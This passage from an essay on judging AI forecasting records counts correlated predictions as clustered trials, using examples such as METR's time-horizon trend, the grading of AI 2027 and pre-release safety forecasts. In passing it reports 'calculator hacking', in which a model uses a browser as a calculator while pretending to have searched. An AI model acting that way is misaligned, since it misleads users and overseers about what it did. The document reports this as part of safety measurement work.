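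Because the questions ask for the best score in the whole field, one developer's failure matters less than it would for a prediction about that developer's model. Without Opus 4.5, the best SWE-bench score in Anthropic's comparison would have been 77.9%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the forecast would have missed by 10 points instead of 7. The Cybench result depended more on Opus 4.5. Anthropic's previous best model there, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.60. If Opus 4.5 had come out a few weeks late and no other company had done better, the survey's worst forecast would have been nearly exact.

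The events most likely to move all five results, such as a new training method or a chip shortage, affect the whole industry, and the survey covers only one year of them. The five benchmarks therefore form one cluster, equivalent to 3.6 independent trials at ρ = 0.1, 2.3 at 0.3 and 1.5 at 0.6. The median correlation between benchmarks, 0.73, would give 1.3, but this is only an illustration because it measures correlation between models' scores, not between forecast errors.

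As in the example record, the errors alone can't determine ρ. A strong shared component would not show in a year close to what forecasters expected, so the correlation could be strong even though it looks weak, with four forecasts too low and one too high.

### What 421 forecasters add

The number of respondents doesn't change this count. On RE-Bench, 149 respondents gave a valid 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 129 of the intervals, or 86.6%, contained the actual best score of 1.13. If these were 149 independent trials, the standard error around the expected 80% would be 3.3 points, and 86.6% would be mild evidence that people made their intervals too wide. But all 149 intervals were checked against the same score, and many would have missed it if it had been 0.7.

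Coverage on other questions also depended heavily on the outcome. It was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for AI company revenue. Across all seven questions with intervals, 77.5% of the 906 intervals contained the result. Treating the intervals as independent gives a 95% margin of about ±3 points, while treating each question as one trial gives about ±10. Even the wider margin assumes that the seven questions are unrelated.

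More respondents make the median steadier and allow comparisons between people, but those comparisons still rest on the same few outcomes. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the second group scored slightly better on the benchmarks (p = 0.39). The test treats each respondent as a trial, so even a tiny p-value would have shown only that one group did better on these five results. The other group could do better in a different year.

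AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st on a leaderboard of 413, and that they did especially well on Cybench and on public concern about AI. It lists only staff who agreed to share their names. A high rank earned largely on two questions is a promising sign, but we would learn more about these forecasters from one more year of results than from another thousand competitors.

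### The o3 announcement as a common shock

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%, and the median forecast made before the announcement was already too low when the year began. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points below the eventual result before o3 and around 10 points above it afterward.

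So the nearly perfect forecast of 40% combines a group that was far too pessimistic with a group that was somewhat too optimistic. Of the people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before o3 and 275 after. A different mix of the two groups would have moved the median and could have made the survey's most accurate forecast wrong.

Binksmith and colleagues found that forecasts made after the o3 announcement were generally higher, so one piece of news also moved the forecasts together. An analyst should split the survey at the announcement and report two records. In the earlier record, o3 is a common shock that the forecasters failed to foresee. The later forecasters already knew about o3 and deserve no credit for predicting the jump. The split also affects rankings, as with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who was 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before the announcement.

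The survey materials contained another shared cause of error. They gave 35% as the best Cybench score, although the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. They also gave starting revenue of $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, when the year-end total was about $6.4 billion. Anyone who extended growth from those numbers would have been too low on both questions, and the median forecasts were too low on both.

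### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey's other questions concerned the effects of AI, and its forecasters did worse on them. Three asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' risks:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk reaches "medium" | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk reaches "medium" | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk reaches "high" | 30% | Yes |
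| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median was on the right side of 50% for two of the three risk ratings. Scored by the squared gap between probability and outcome, the three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% each time. All three results depend on one company's judgement of its own models. OpenAI's Deep Research settled the cybersecurity question and o3-mini the one about autonomy, both before OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the change to make the biological and chemical question impossible to resolve, but the survey eventually counted it as a yes. (A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.)

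Revenue was nearly twice what forecasters predicted, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. The same people had forecast benchmarks well that year. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on revenue and public concern. These two questions also add more independent evidence than a sixth benchmark would have, because a surprise in the technology needn't produce the same surprise in sales or polls. Any claim that the crowd can forecast AI in general has to take them into account, and they make it look much weaker.

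For benchmarks alone, the honest sentence is:

The median forecaster made five benchmark predictions. Three or four were close, depending on the tolerance. Results from models spanning two to four generations and at least two lineages resolved the predictions in a single year. The record amounts to about 1.5 to 3.6 independent trials.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, including 15 quantitative ones. For each quantitative prediction, it estimated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's pace, rather than marking the prediction right or wrong.

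Some of the results were:

- SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of 2025, when the scenario had 85%. Claude Opus 4.1 set the actual score.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario had that figure in June.
- Computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the size of the largest training run.

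The project puts the overall pace at 58–66% of the scenario's when it averages by category. Averaging over the 15 predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of average changes the projected dates. At 65%, the project calculates that the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The same arithmetic at 84% gives roughly spring 2027 to mid-2028.

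The project prefers the averages by category because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which it considers less central. Most of its uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of computing power makes a model, and capability can be measured directly. Clustering is a reason to average by category regardless of the predictions' importance, because the seven share causes such as chip supply and investment.

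The article doesn't give an average for the seven computing-power predictions, but "mostly on pace" suggests about 90–100%. For all 15 predictions to average 75%, the other eight would then have to average 53–62%. Counting the seven as one prediction, with no other change, lowers the overall pace to 58–65%, almost the same as the project's range. But this assumes that the seven are perfectly correlated. At ρ = 0.3, they count as 2.5 independent predictions, and the overall pace is 64–69%.

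So dependence among the predictions justifies most of the move from 75% to the project's figure, and the rest relies on the project's judgement about which predictions matter more. That judgement makes sense for someone who wants to know when AI will automate programming, but less so for someone grading the project's forecasting skill, who has no reason to discount its successes on computing power beyond their correlation. The median of 84% is especially fragile because it is the eighth-highest of 15 values, so seven related predictions can almost determine it.

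To its credit, the project printed all the averages. The one it prefers makes its own scenario look worse, so that preference isn't self-serving.

One outcome can also receive two grades. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the project's graph, which contained an error. The lower grade is the right one for anyone who relied on the graph in April 2025, because a forecaster can't replace a published prediction with the one they meant to publish.

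All 15 predictions come from one scenario, and a mistaken view of the overall speed of progress would affect nearly all of them. They also cover less than one year, which is too short to settle much, as later news shows. At the end of 2025, AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised a study of Anthropic in which the evaluator METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

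Treated as one cluster, the 15 predictions count as 6.3 independent trials at ρ = 0.1, 2.9 at 0.3 and 1.6 at 0.6. The ρ values come from evidence about test scores, so they are even rougher guesses for predictions about finance and computing power.

The scenario made 15 quantitative predictions for 2025. Measured by category, progress ran at 58–66% of the predicted pace. Measured by prediction, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The grading article identifies the model generation and lineage behind only one result. The record counts as about 1.6 to 6 independent trials.

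This record and the AI Digest survey are not fully independent evidence. Both overestimated SWE-bench Verified in 2025, so the second miss adds little evidence beyond the first. The grading also uses METR's measurements of task length, which have themselves become a prediction record.

### METR's time-horizon trend

METR tests AI models on tasks, mainly in software, and measures or estimates how long the same tasks take skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each model makes six attempts at each task, and that METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People have used this trend to forecast AI ever since,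 and could easily count every new model near the trend line as another confirmation.

The original paper covered 13 models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the first version of the test had measured 33 models by January 2026, and the 17 that had been the best of their time determined the trend. Few developers made these models. Every model the article names comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and xAI's Grok 4 came out after the original paper. The data points before 2023 are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, all from OpenAI.

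For the full period, METR gives a doubling time of 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. It calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which draws new data sets at random from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result for each. Reproducing the analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the bootstrap, according to a METR (2026) note on the method's limitations. METR resamples families of tasks, individual tasks and attempts, but not models. The interval therefore shows how much the doubling time might change with other tasks, but not how much it might change if developers had produced other models.

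That second source of variation can be large over short periods. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart in November 2025, with horizons of 173 and 289 minutes on the original tasks. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February, the doubling time is 165 days using the first model and 115 days using the second. Some of the gap is measurement noise, and a fitted line is steadier than a calculation from two points, but one release can clearly change the estimated doubling time.

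### Nine confirmations of two different trends

Suppose someone had started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and predicted every later model with the seven-month trend. METR's table of estimates contains nine later models. The table below also includes the predictions of a trend that doubles every 3.6 months. All values are in minutes.

| Model (2025) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Measured, with 95% interval |
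|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April) | 66 | 77 | 94 (48–165) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May) | 75 | 97 | 75 (38–132) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | 75 | 97 | 86 (44–144) |
| Grok 4 (July) | 87 | 131 | 109 (48–235) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | 96 | 155 | 114 (56–215) |
| GPT-5 (August) | 96 | 157 | 138 (68–281) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 115 | 220 | 122 (59–252) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | 136 | 303 | 173 (81–411) |
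| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 138 | 313 | 289 (110–1,268) |

All nine intervals contain both the seven-month trend's prediction and that of the trend that is almost twice as fast. The nine successes therefore give almost no reason to prefer one trend over the other.

The measured values are more informative. None is below the seven-month prediction, and eight are below the faster one, which suggests a trend between the two. But these comparisons all start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon, so a different value for that one model can reverse most of the record. If its horizon had been 75 minutes, well inside its interval of 28 to 94, six of the nine models would have fallen below the seven-month trend instead of none.

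The nine models were also measured on the same tasks. When METR revised its collection from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with no contribution from new models.

However, errors in the tasks don't always affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, the trend line is lower but has the same slope. A shared error can therefore make a prediction of a model's horizon wrong without affecting a prediction of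 the growth rate. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but this remains untested.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. This unevenness alone could explain quick gains by several models in a row within the easier range.

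### How the doubling time changed

The trend has sped up since March 2025. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had been doubling about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

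| Published | Period and tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019, original tasks | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | During 2025, original tasks | About 135 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days (129–211) |
| January 2026 | Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days (107–161) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Latest trend, including new, harder tasks | About 110 days |

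The rows cover different periods and tasks, so the increase from 89 days in January to 110 days in November doesn't show that progress slowed. But every later estimate gives a shorter doubling time than the original one. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 8 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks.

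Someone who counted each 2025 model as a fresh confirmation of the seven-month trend would have grown more confident in a forecast that soon proved much too low, although the original paper did mention a possible acceleration in 2024. Refitting the line after every release doesn't produce confirmations either, because a model used to set the slope can't also be used to test it. A real test requires fixing the line beforehand and stating the range outside which a new model would count against it.

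The trend counts only record-setting models, so a disappointing model drops out instead of pulling the line down, which makes failure harder to see. METR also warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Two months earlier it had corrected a mistake in its statistical method that affected its measurements, another shared cause unrelated to AI progress.

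More recent points may be even less independent. According to the study that Mowshowitz summarises, most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI doing AI research. If each model helps to build the next, an unusually good model would improve its successors too, so several points above the line could have the same cause.

The nine models of 2025 belong to about five generations, if o3, GPT-5 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude 4, Claude 4.5 and Grok 4 each count as one. The developers haven't disclosed enough to confirm this grouping. All nine predictions share a starting point, a set of tasks and a period, so they form one cluster. That cluster is equivalent to 5 independent trials at ρ = 0.1, 2.6 at ρ = 0.3 and 1.6 at ρ = 0.6.

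The seven-month trend gave nine predictions for 2025. All fell inside the measured intervals, but none was higher than the measured value. The models that tested them came from about five generations and three lineages. The record amounts to about 1.6 to 5 independent trials, too few to distinguish this trend from one almost twice as fast.

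## Planning predictions that add independent evidence

A forecaster who wants a stronger record can ask more questions about each generation or cover more generations. In the example record, with ρ at 0.5, doubling the questions from six to twelve per generation raises the effective sample size only from 6.9 to 7.4. Adding a fifth generation of six questions raises it to 8.6, which is about three times the gain with a quarter as many new predictions. However, the forecaster can write more questions immediately but may have to wait months for another generation.

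### The price of a question and of a generation

Covering a generation takes work besides writing questions, such as tracing the base model and getting access to it. Suppose this work costs as much as nine questions. For a fixed budget, multiplying the variance of the success rate by the total cost and finding the minimum gives the best number of questions:

questions per generation = √[(cost of a generation / cost of a question) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

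The best number of questions per generation is nine at ρ = 0.1, six at 0.2, and two or three at 0.6. The more alike the outcomes within a generation are, the fewer questions the forecaster should ask about it.

Often the number of generations is fixed. Hemming and colleagues rearrange the usual formula for medical trials with this problem. In the terms of a prediction record, the number of questions needed to reach N independent trials is:

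questions per generation = N(1 − ρ) / (G − Nρ)

With four generations and ρ at 0.3, reaching 10 independent trials takes seven questions per generation. Reaching 12 takes 21 and reaching 13 takes 91, but 14 is impossible because the ceiling, G/ρ, is about 13.3. At ρ = 0.6, even seven independent trials are impossible. Hemming and colleagues also advise checking whether equal cluster sizes would make an infeasible plan feasible, so a forecaster should try spreading the questions evenly across generations before giving up on a target.

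### Which generation to add

The figure of 8.6 assumes that the fifth generation has nothing in common with the other four. The correlations used earlier for related generations were 0.5 within a generation, 0.3 between generations from one developer and 0.1 between developers. With those values, and a third invented developer called Cedar, the choice of generation matters a great deal:

| Plan | Predictions | Equivalent independent trials |
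|---|---|---|
| The example record as it stands | 24 | 3.7 |
| Twelve questions on each of the same four generations | 48 | 3.8 |
| Six more questions, on a third Alder generation | 30 | 3.8 |
| Six more questions, on Cedar's first generation | 30 | 4.4 |
| Two questions on one generation from each of 12 developers | 24 | 6.5 |

Adding another Alder generation provides no more independent evidence than doubling the number of questions, because it resembles the two Alder generations already in the record. The last plan adds the most independent evidence, even though it uses no more predictions than the original.

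The 12-developer plan may add less evidence than a correlation of 0.1 implies, because rival developers may not be that separate. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models' rankings with each other and with those of human readers. It found that, relative to how consistently each model agrees with itself, models from rival laboratories agree about as closely as variants from one vendor. The pattern held in four models that the researchers tested only after committing their predictions. This doesn't measure ρ, but it is a reason to try a higher value. If the correlation between developers were also 0.3, the 12-developer plan would be worth 3.0 trials and the original 2.7, a difference that would hardly justify following 12 companies.

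Adding developers also changes what the record can support a claim about. Few companies make leading models, so a record covering 12 developers will include several that don't. That suits a claim about AI developers in general, but someone who mainly wants to know about Alder's next model would do better to ask more of the questions about Alder.

New training recipes are harder to plan for than new developers, because companies rarely announce them beforehand. They are still worth seeking out, since a long record under one recipe is little evidence about the next. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions, many of which share a base model. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of models built with a given amount of computing power stay below. They fitted this limit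 to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. The limit kept rising on competition mathematics and moved somewhat on a test of following instructions.

The study divides those 7,000 models into four periods, so they provide only three tests of whether a limit holds from one period to the next. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the limit. A forecaster who wants to claim skill across recipes should therefore make a few predictions about every model that might introduce a new recipe, and accept that some of these models will be ordinary updates.

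### Predicting differences

Subtracting one score from another removes whatever affects both equally. Subtracting the score of Alder 2's small model from that of its large model removes the luck of their shared training. Subtracting Alder 1's score from Alder 2's removes Alder's lasting strengths, and subtracting Birch 2's score instead removes anything that raised the whole industry's scores that year.

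If the forecaster's errors on two scores each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error on the difference between the scores has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The difference is therefore easier to predict than a single score only when ρ is above 0.5. For example, the variance is 0.4σ² at ρ = 0.8, but 1.6σ² at ρ = 0.2, because little of the error cancels.

Comparing several pairs adds independence because the pairs no longer share the cancelled cause. The pairs shouldn't overlap, because an unexpected result for a shared generation affects both comparisons. If Alder 2 does unexpectedly well, the improvement from Alder 1 to Alder 2 will be larger than predicted and the improvement from Alder 2 to Alder 3 smaller. The average improvement across a chain of consecutive generations depends only on the first and last generations, however many lie between them.

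The subtraction also removes the overall level, as it does in biologists' independent contrasts. A forecaster might correctly predict that Alder 3 will beat Birch 3 by five points while overestimating both scores by 20 points.

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to predict changes between releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used these rates to forecast misbehaviour after release in 20 categories for each of three models in the GPT-5 series. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases.

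That figure leaves out the smaller changes, and nobody knows before release which changes will be large. A preregistered test on GPT-5.4 covered all 20 categories and compared the forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66).

It did beat forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests (p = 0.047), which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But that p-value comes from flipping the signs of nine categories as if they were separate trials, when all nine results came from one release. Flipping signs by release would leave only one sign to flip, so the p-value could be no lower than 0.5.

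The largest errors also seem to have a common source. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, against a forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and suspect the software they used to generate replies. An analyst who treats the three releases as unrelated would count the 60 forecasts as 5 independent trials if ρ is 0.6 and 21 if it is 0.1. Treating the releases as one cluster is more reasonable, because they share a series and software, and lowers those counts to 1.6 and 8.7.

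### Changing one ingredient on purpose

Researchers who control training can create useful differences between models instead of waiting for them to arise. They train two copies of a model, changing one part of the training setup, and the forecaster predicts the effect. Almost all other influences are the same for both copies, so they cancel out when the copies are compared.

Predictions about the effects of one change still form a single cluster. In OpenAI's experiment with reinforcement-learning data, one change shifted the results of dozens of behaviour tests, so correct predictions about them would mostly have had one cause. Testing many changes on more than one base model, with a few predictions for each change, adds more independent evidence. Suppose researchers try eight changes on three base models and the forecaster predicts one effect for each combination. If the outcomes of two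 predictions have a correlation of 0.4 when they share a change, 0.1 when they share a base model and 0 otherwise, the 24 predictions provide as much evidence as 9.6 independent trials.

Most forecasters can't commission such experiments, but they can tie their predictions to changes that developers make anyway. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) registers 11 forecasts about models that had not yet come out. The forecasts are based on the idea that rewarding models for being helpful makes them too eager to give advice when someone only wants sympathy. If so, new models trained this way should keep getting worse at holding back advice, their scores on traits that the training doesn't target should stay steady, and models trained specifically against flattery should recover.

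All 11 forecasts depend on one mechanism, so they count as far fewer than 11 independent trials. But they include a decline, no change and a recovery, and a general improvement in AI couldn't produce each of these where it was predicted.

All such predictions have a weakness. Developers change many things at once, so someone who can predict the effect of a single change in an experiment may still be wrong about the next flagship model.

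### Fitting rules to public models

If leading models are scarce, a forecaster could use the hundreds of smaller ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* with about 100 public models, including 77 base models from 21 families. They condensed each model's scores on standard benchmarks into three numbers that captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models to predict performance on a harder task from these numbers, and checked it on the stronger models.

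The curves worked much better than ones based on the computing power used in training. On two-digit multiplication, their predictions for the stronger models were typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 35 for the compute-based curves. The same approach predicted the gain that stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning step by step, so it can also forecast the effects of some deliberate changes.

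Ruan and colleagues registered their curves in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models collected by 1 September, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They report that the forecasts held up. This is much better evidence than a good fit to old data, but an analyst should count the new models by family.

However, the method needs the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks before it can predict the harder task, so it doesn't predict how good the next model will be. This narrows the claim, but it also makes the trials more independent, because a botched training run lowers those scores as well as the outcome and needn't cause a prediction error. The test on leading models acting as agents covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on another.

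### One law with five different slopes

A rule can hold in every family and still give the wrong number for the next one. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect things like harmful requests. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families. With plenty of labelled examples, the error E of the best probe followed the same law in each family:

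E = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters, and A and α are constants fitted to each model family. Doubling the model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size would cut the error by 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3. Using the Qwen3.5 slope to predict the error of a large Ministral model would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement from its size.

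The 20 models therefore test at most five times whether the law holds in a new family. One of those tests adds almost no evidence, because OLMo-3 has only two sizes and a straight line fits any two points.

The law is useful within a family. Wu and Wei fitted it to the smaller models and predicted the next larger model's probe error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a line drawn through the two largest models in the fit. These tests cover only the three families with at least four sizes. The best result came from fitting six sizes of Qwen2.5, where 10 of 12 predictions were within 0.02, but all 12 were for the same 72-billion-parameter model. To use the law on a new family, a forecaster first needs several of its smaller models, which a developer may not provide.

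### Training runs that start together

Researchers can also train their own small models with different data, recipes and random seeds (the random choices that set the starting weights and the order of the data). A cheap way is to train one model part of the way and then continue it along several branches. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much variety this loses. They compared how far branches disagree about the next piece of text with how far fully separate runs disagree. The fitted relationship is:

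share of disagreement lost = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

If this lost share serves as a rough value of ρ for runs with a common start, it also gives an effective number of runs:

| Training in common | Disagreement lost | Ten branches are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 17% | 4.0 independent runs |
| 50% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 82% | 1.2 |

Sharing even a short initial stretch of training makes models much less independent. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of extra weights on top of a finished or nearly finished model, reduces independence further. Disagreement between LoRA versions was two to four times smaller than between full branches from the same point. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model may therefore provide little more evidence than a single version.

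The conversion is only approximate, because disagreement about text isn't the same as variation in a forecaster's errors. The fully separate runs also used the same recipe and drew on the same data, so they show how much chance affects results under that recipe, but not what a different recipe would do.

### When the frontier model is not in the population

A hundred independent small models would add a hundred trials about small models like them. These trials would be evidence about the next leading model only if it behaves like a larger member of the same population.

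Suppose a forecaster's method succeeds on 90% of 100 independent small models, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points. Suppose also that success rates on leading models typically differ from those on small ones by 15 points in either direction. The combined uncertainty for a claim about leading models is then √(3² + 15²), or 15.3 points. Training 1,000 small models instead would reduce it only to 15.0.

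Two findings give good reason to expect a gap. In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that ordinary 95% intervals around a fitted scaling law contained the results only 61% of the time at scales larger than those used for the fit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between separately trained models shrinks by roughly 17% to 37% for every tenfold increase in size, so chance variation among small models overstates the variation among large ones.

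The gap can be measured only by predicting the results of large models from small ones and then checking the predictions. In May 2026, the computer scientist Percy Liang described one such test in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, the Marin team predicted that its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, would be 2.252. The model did better than predicted. The result is one trial of the step from small to large, however many small runs went into the forecast. It also shows why a registered number needs a tolerance, since a lower loss than predicted could count as a success for the model and an error for the forecaster.

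Small models are therefore most useful for ruling out bad methods with little compute. A method that fails on dozens of unrelated small models probably isn't worth using for one of the few predictions that a leading model can test.

### Testing how well someone understands one model

Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a test of whether a developer understands a particular model. Someone runs a first set of tests on the model and shows the developer the results. The developer then predicts the results of a second set without running it, and a judge grades the predictions. In Chan's example, a regulator writes the second set, keeps the developer in a monitored environment, and asks it to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing, closer monitoring after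 release, or a delay.

The number of independent trials depends on what the regulator wants to conclude. A claim about this model alone only has to extend to new questions, so 20 well-separated tasks count as about 20 trials. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time. For a claim that the developer will also understand its next model, the 20 tasks form one cluster and count as about three trials at ρ = 0.3. A regulator who wants to rely on a developer's judgement about future models should repeat the test on each new generation.

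Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. This removes credit for predictions that anyone with those facts could have made. The regulator can also limit the developer's time, computing power or knowledge of the second set, though limits that are too strict would prevent the developer from predicting even a model it understands well.

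Chan raises several doubts about the idea. A developer might learn more by running a wider range of tests. People may also be so uniformly bad at these predictions that the scores don't distinguish one developer from another. And because underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, a regulator might punish underestimates more heavily, which would encourage developers to exaggerate every ability. That would push all their errors in one direction and make the predictions less independent. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction and penalising consistent overestimation.

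### What to register beforehand

The best existing template comes from research that uses language models to analyse data, where researchers can adjust the prompts until the model gives the answer they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recommends fixing the whole procedure in advance and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It should also cover models from new families and specify when to discard a model that gives too many unusable answers.

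The wait for the next model can be short. Thomas and colleagues followed 20 models from four companies between August 2025 and May 2026, and someone who registered a prediction on a random day would have waited 14.5 days on average. But not every new model is a new generation, so a prediction record needs a stricter rule than waiting for the next model.

Their own experiment shows why a registration should also define the clusters. Seven prompting set-ups had produced a false finding on GPT-5.4. On Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after they registered, six of the seven no longer did. All seven results came from the same change of model, so they are worth only about 2.5 independent trials at ρ = 0.3. In an analysis of one task across many models, 17 of 23 false findings disappeared on the next model. Their interval for that proportion, 53.5% to 87.5%, treats the 23 cases as independent,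 although they come from only 12 starting models.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a set of guidelines for medical trials in which groups of patients switch treatments, asks researchers to state the correlations they assumed. It notes that a single value may not be enough, because the correlation can depend on how far apart in time the measurements are. A forecaster should likewise register one range for the correlation between predictions within a model generation and another for the correlation between predictions in successive generations.

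For its next round, the example record might have this registration:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Predictions | A score and an 80% interval on two tests for each eligible model, fixed before anyone announces the model |
| Eligible models | The first general-purpose model from each of Alder, Birch and Cedar that has a new base or a major new recipe |
| Clusters | One per generation, with developer and release period recorded as wider links |
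| Assumed ρ | 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 within a generation; 0, 0.1 and 0.3 between generations |
| Target claim | How often the forecaster's intervals will contain the scores of future generations from these three developers |
| Unknown descent | Put the model in the cluster of its most likely relative, and also report the count with the model as a separate cluster |
| Missing results | List the prediction as unresolved, and don't replace it with one about another model |

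The rule for unknown descent prevents the forecaster from deciding, after seeing the results, that a success was independent and a failure was a near-copy. If the developer later discloses the base model, or a lineage test settles the question, the analyst can drop the figure that no longer applies.

The registration should fix the method as well as the predictions. Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts before looking at GPT-5.4's results in use, but the forecasts included a software update made after the model's release. They disclose this, so readers can take it into account. The registry in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* usefully adds a threshold that would refute each forecast and a promise to report every result. But some of the thresholds apply to "any release", so those forecasts become harder to satisfy as more models come out. Fixing the number of eligible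 models avoids this.

### Signs of a badly planned record

Many problems are visible before any results come in, when they are still easy to repair:

| Sign | Why it adds little evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of "over 50%", "over 60%" and "over 70%" on one test | One score settles all three | Predict the score, with an interval |
| Separate predictions for the large, small and programming versions of one model | One training run affects them all | Keep one version, or register them as one cluster |
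| Most questions concern one famous model | Its result dominates the success rate | Ask the same number about each generation |
| Every prediction expects improvement | General progress makes them all come true | Add predictions of what will stay flat or get worse |
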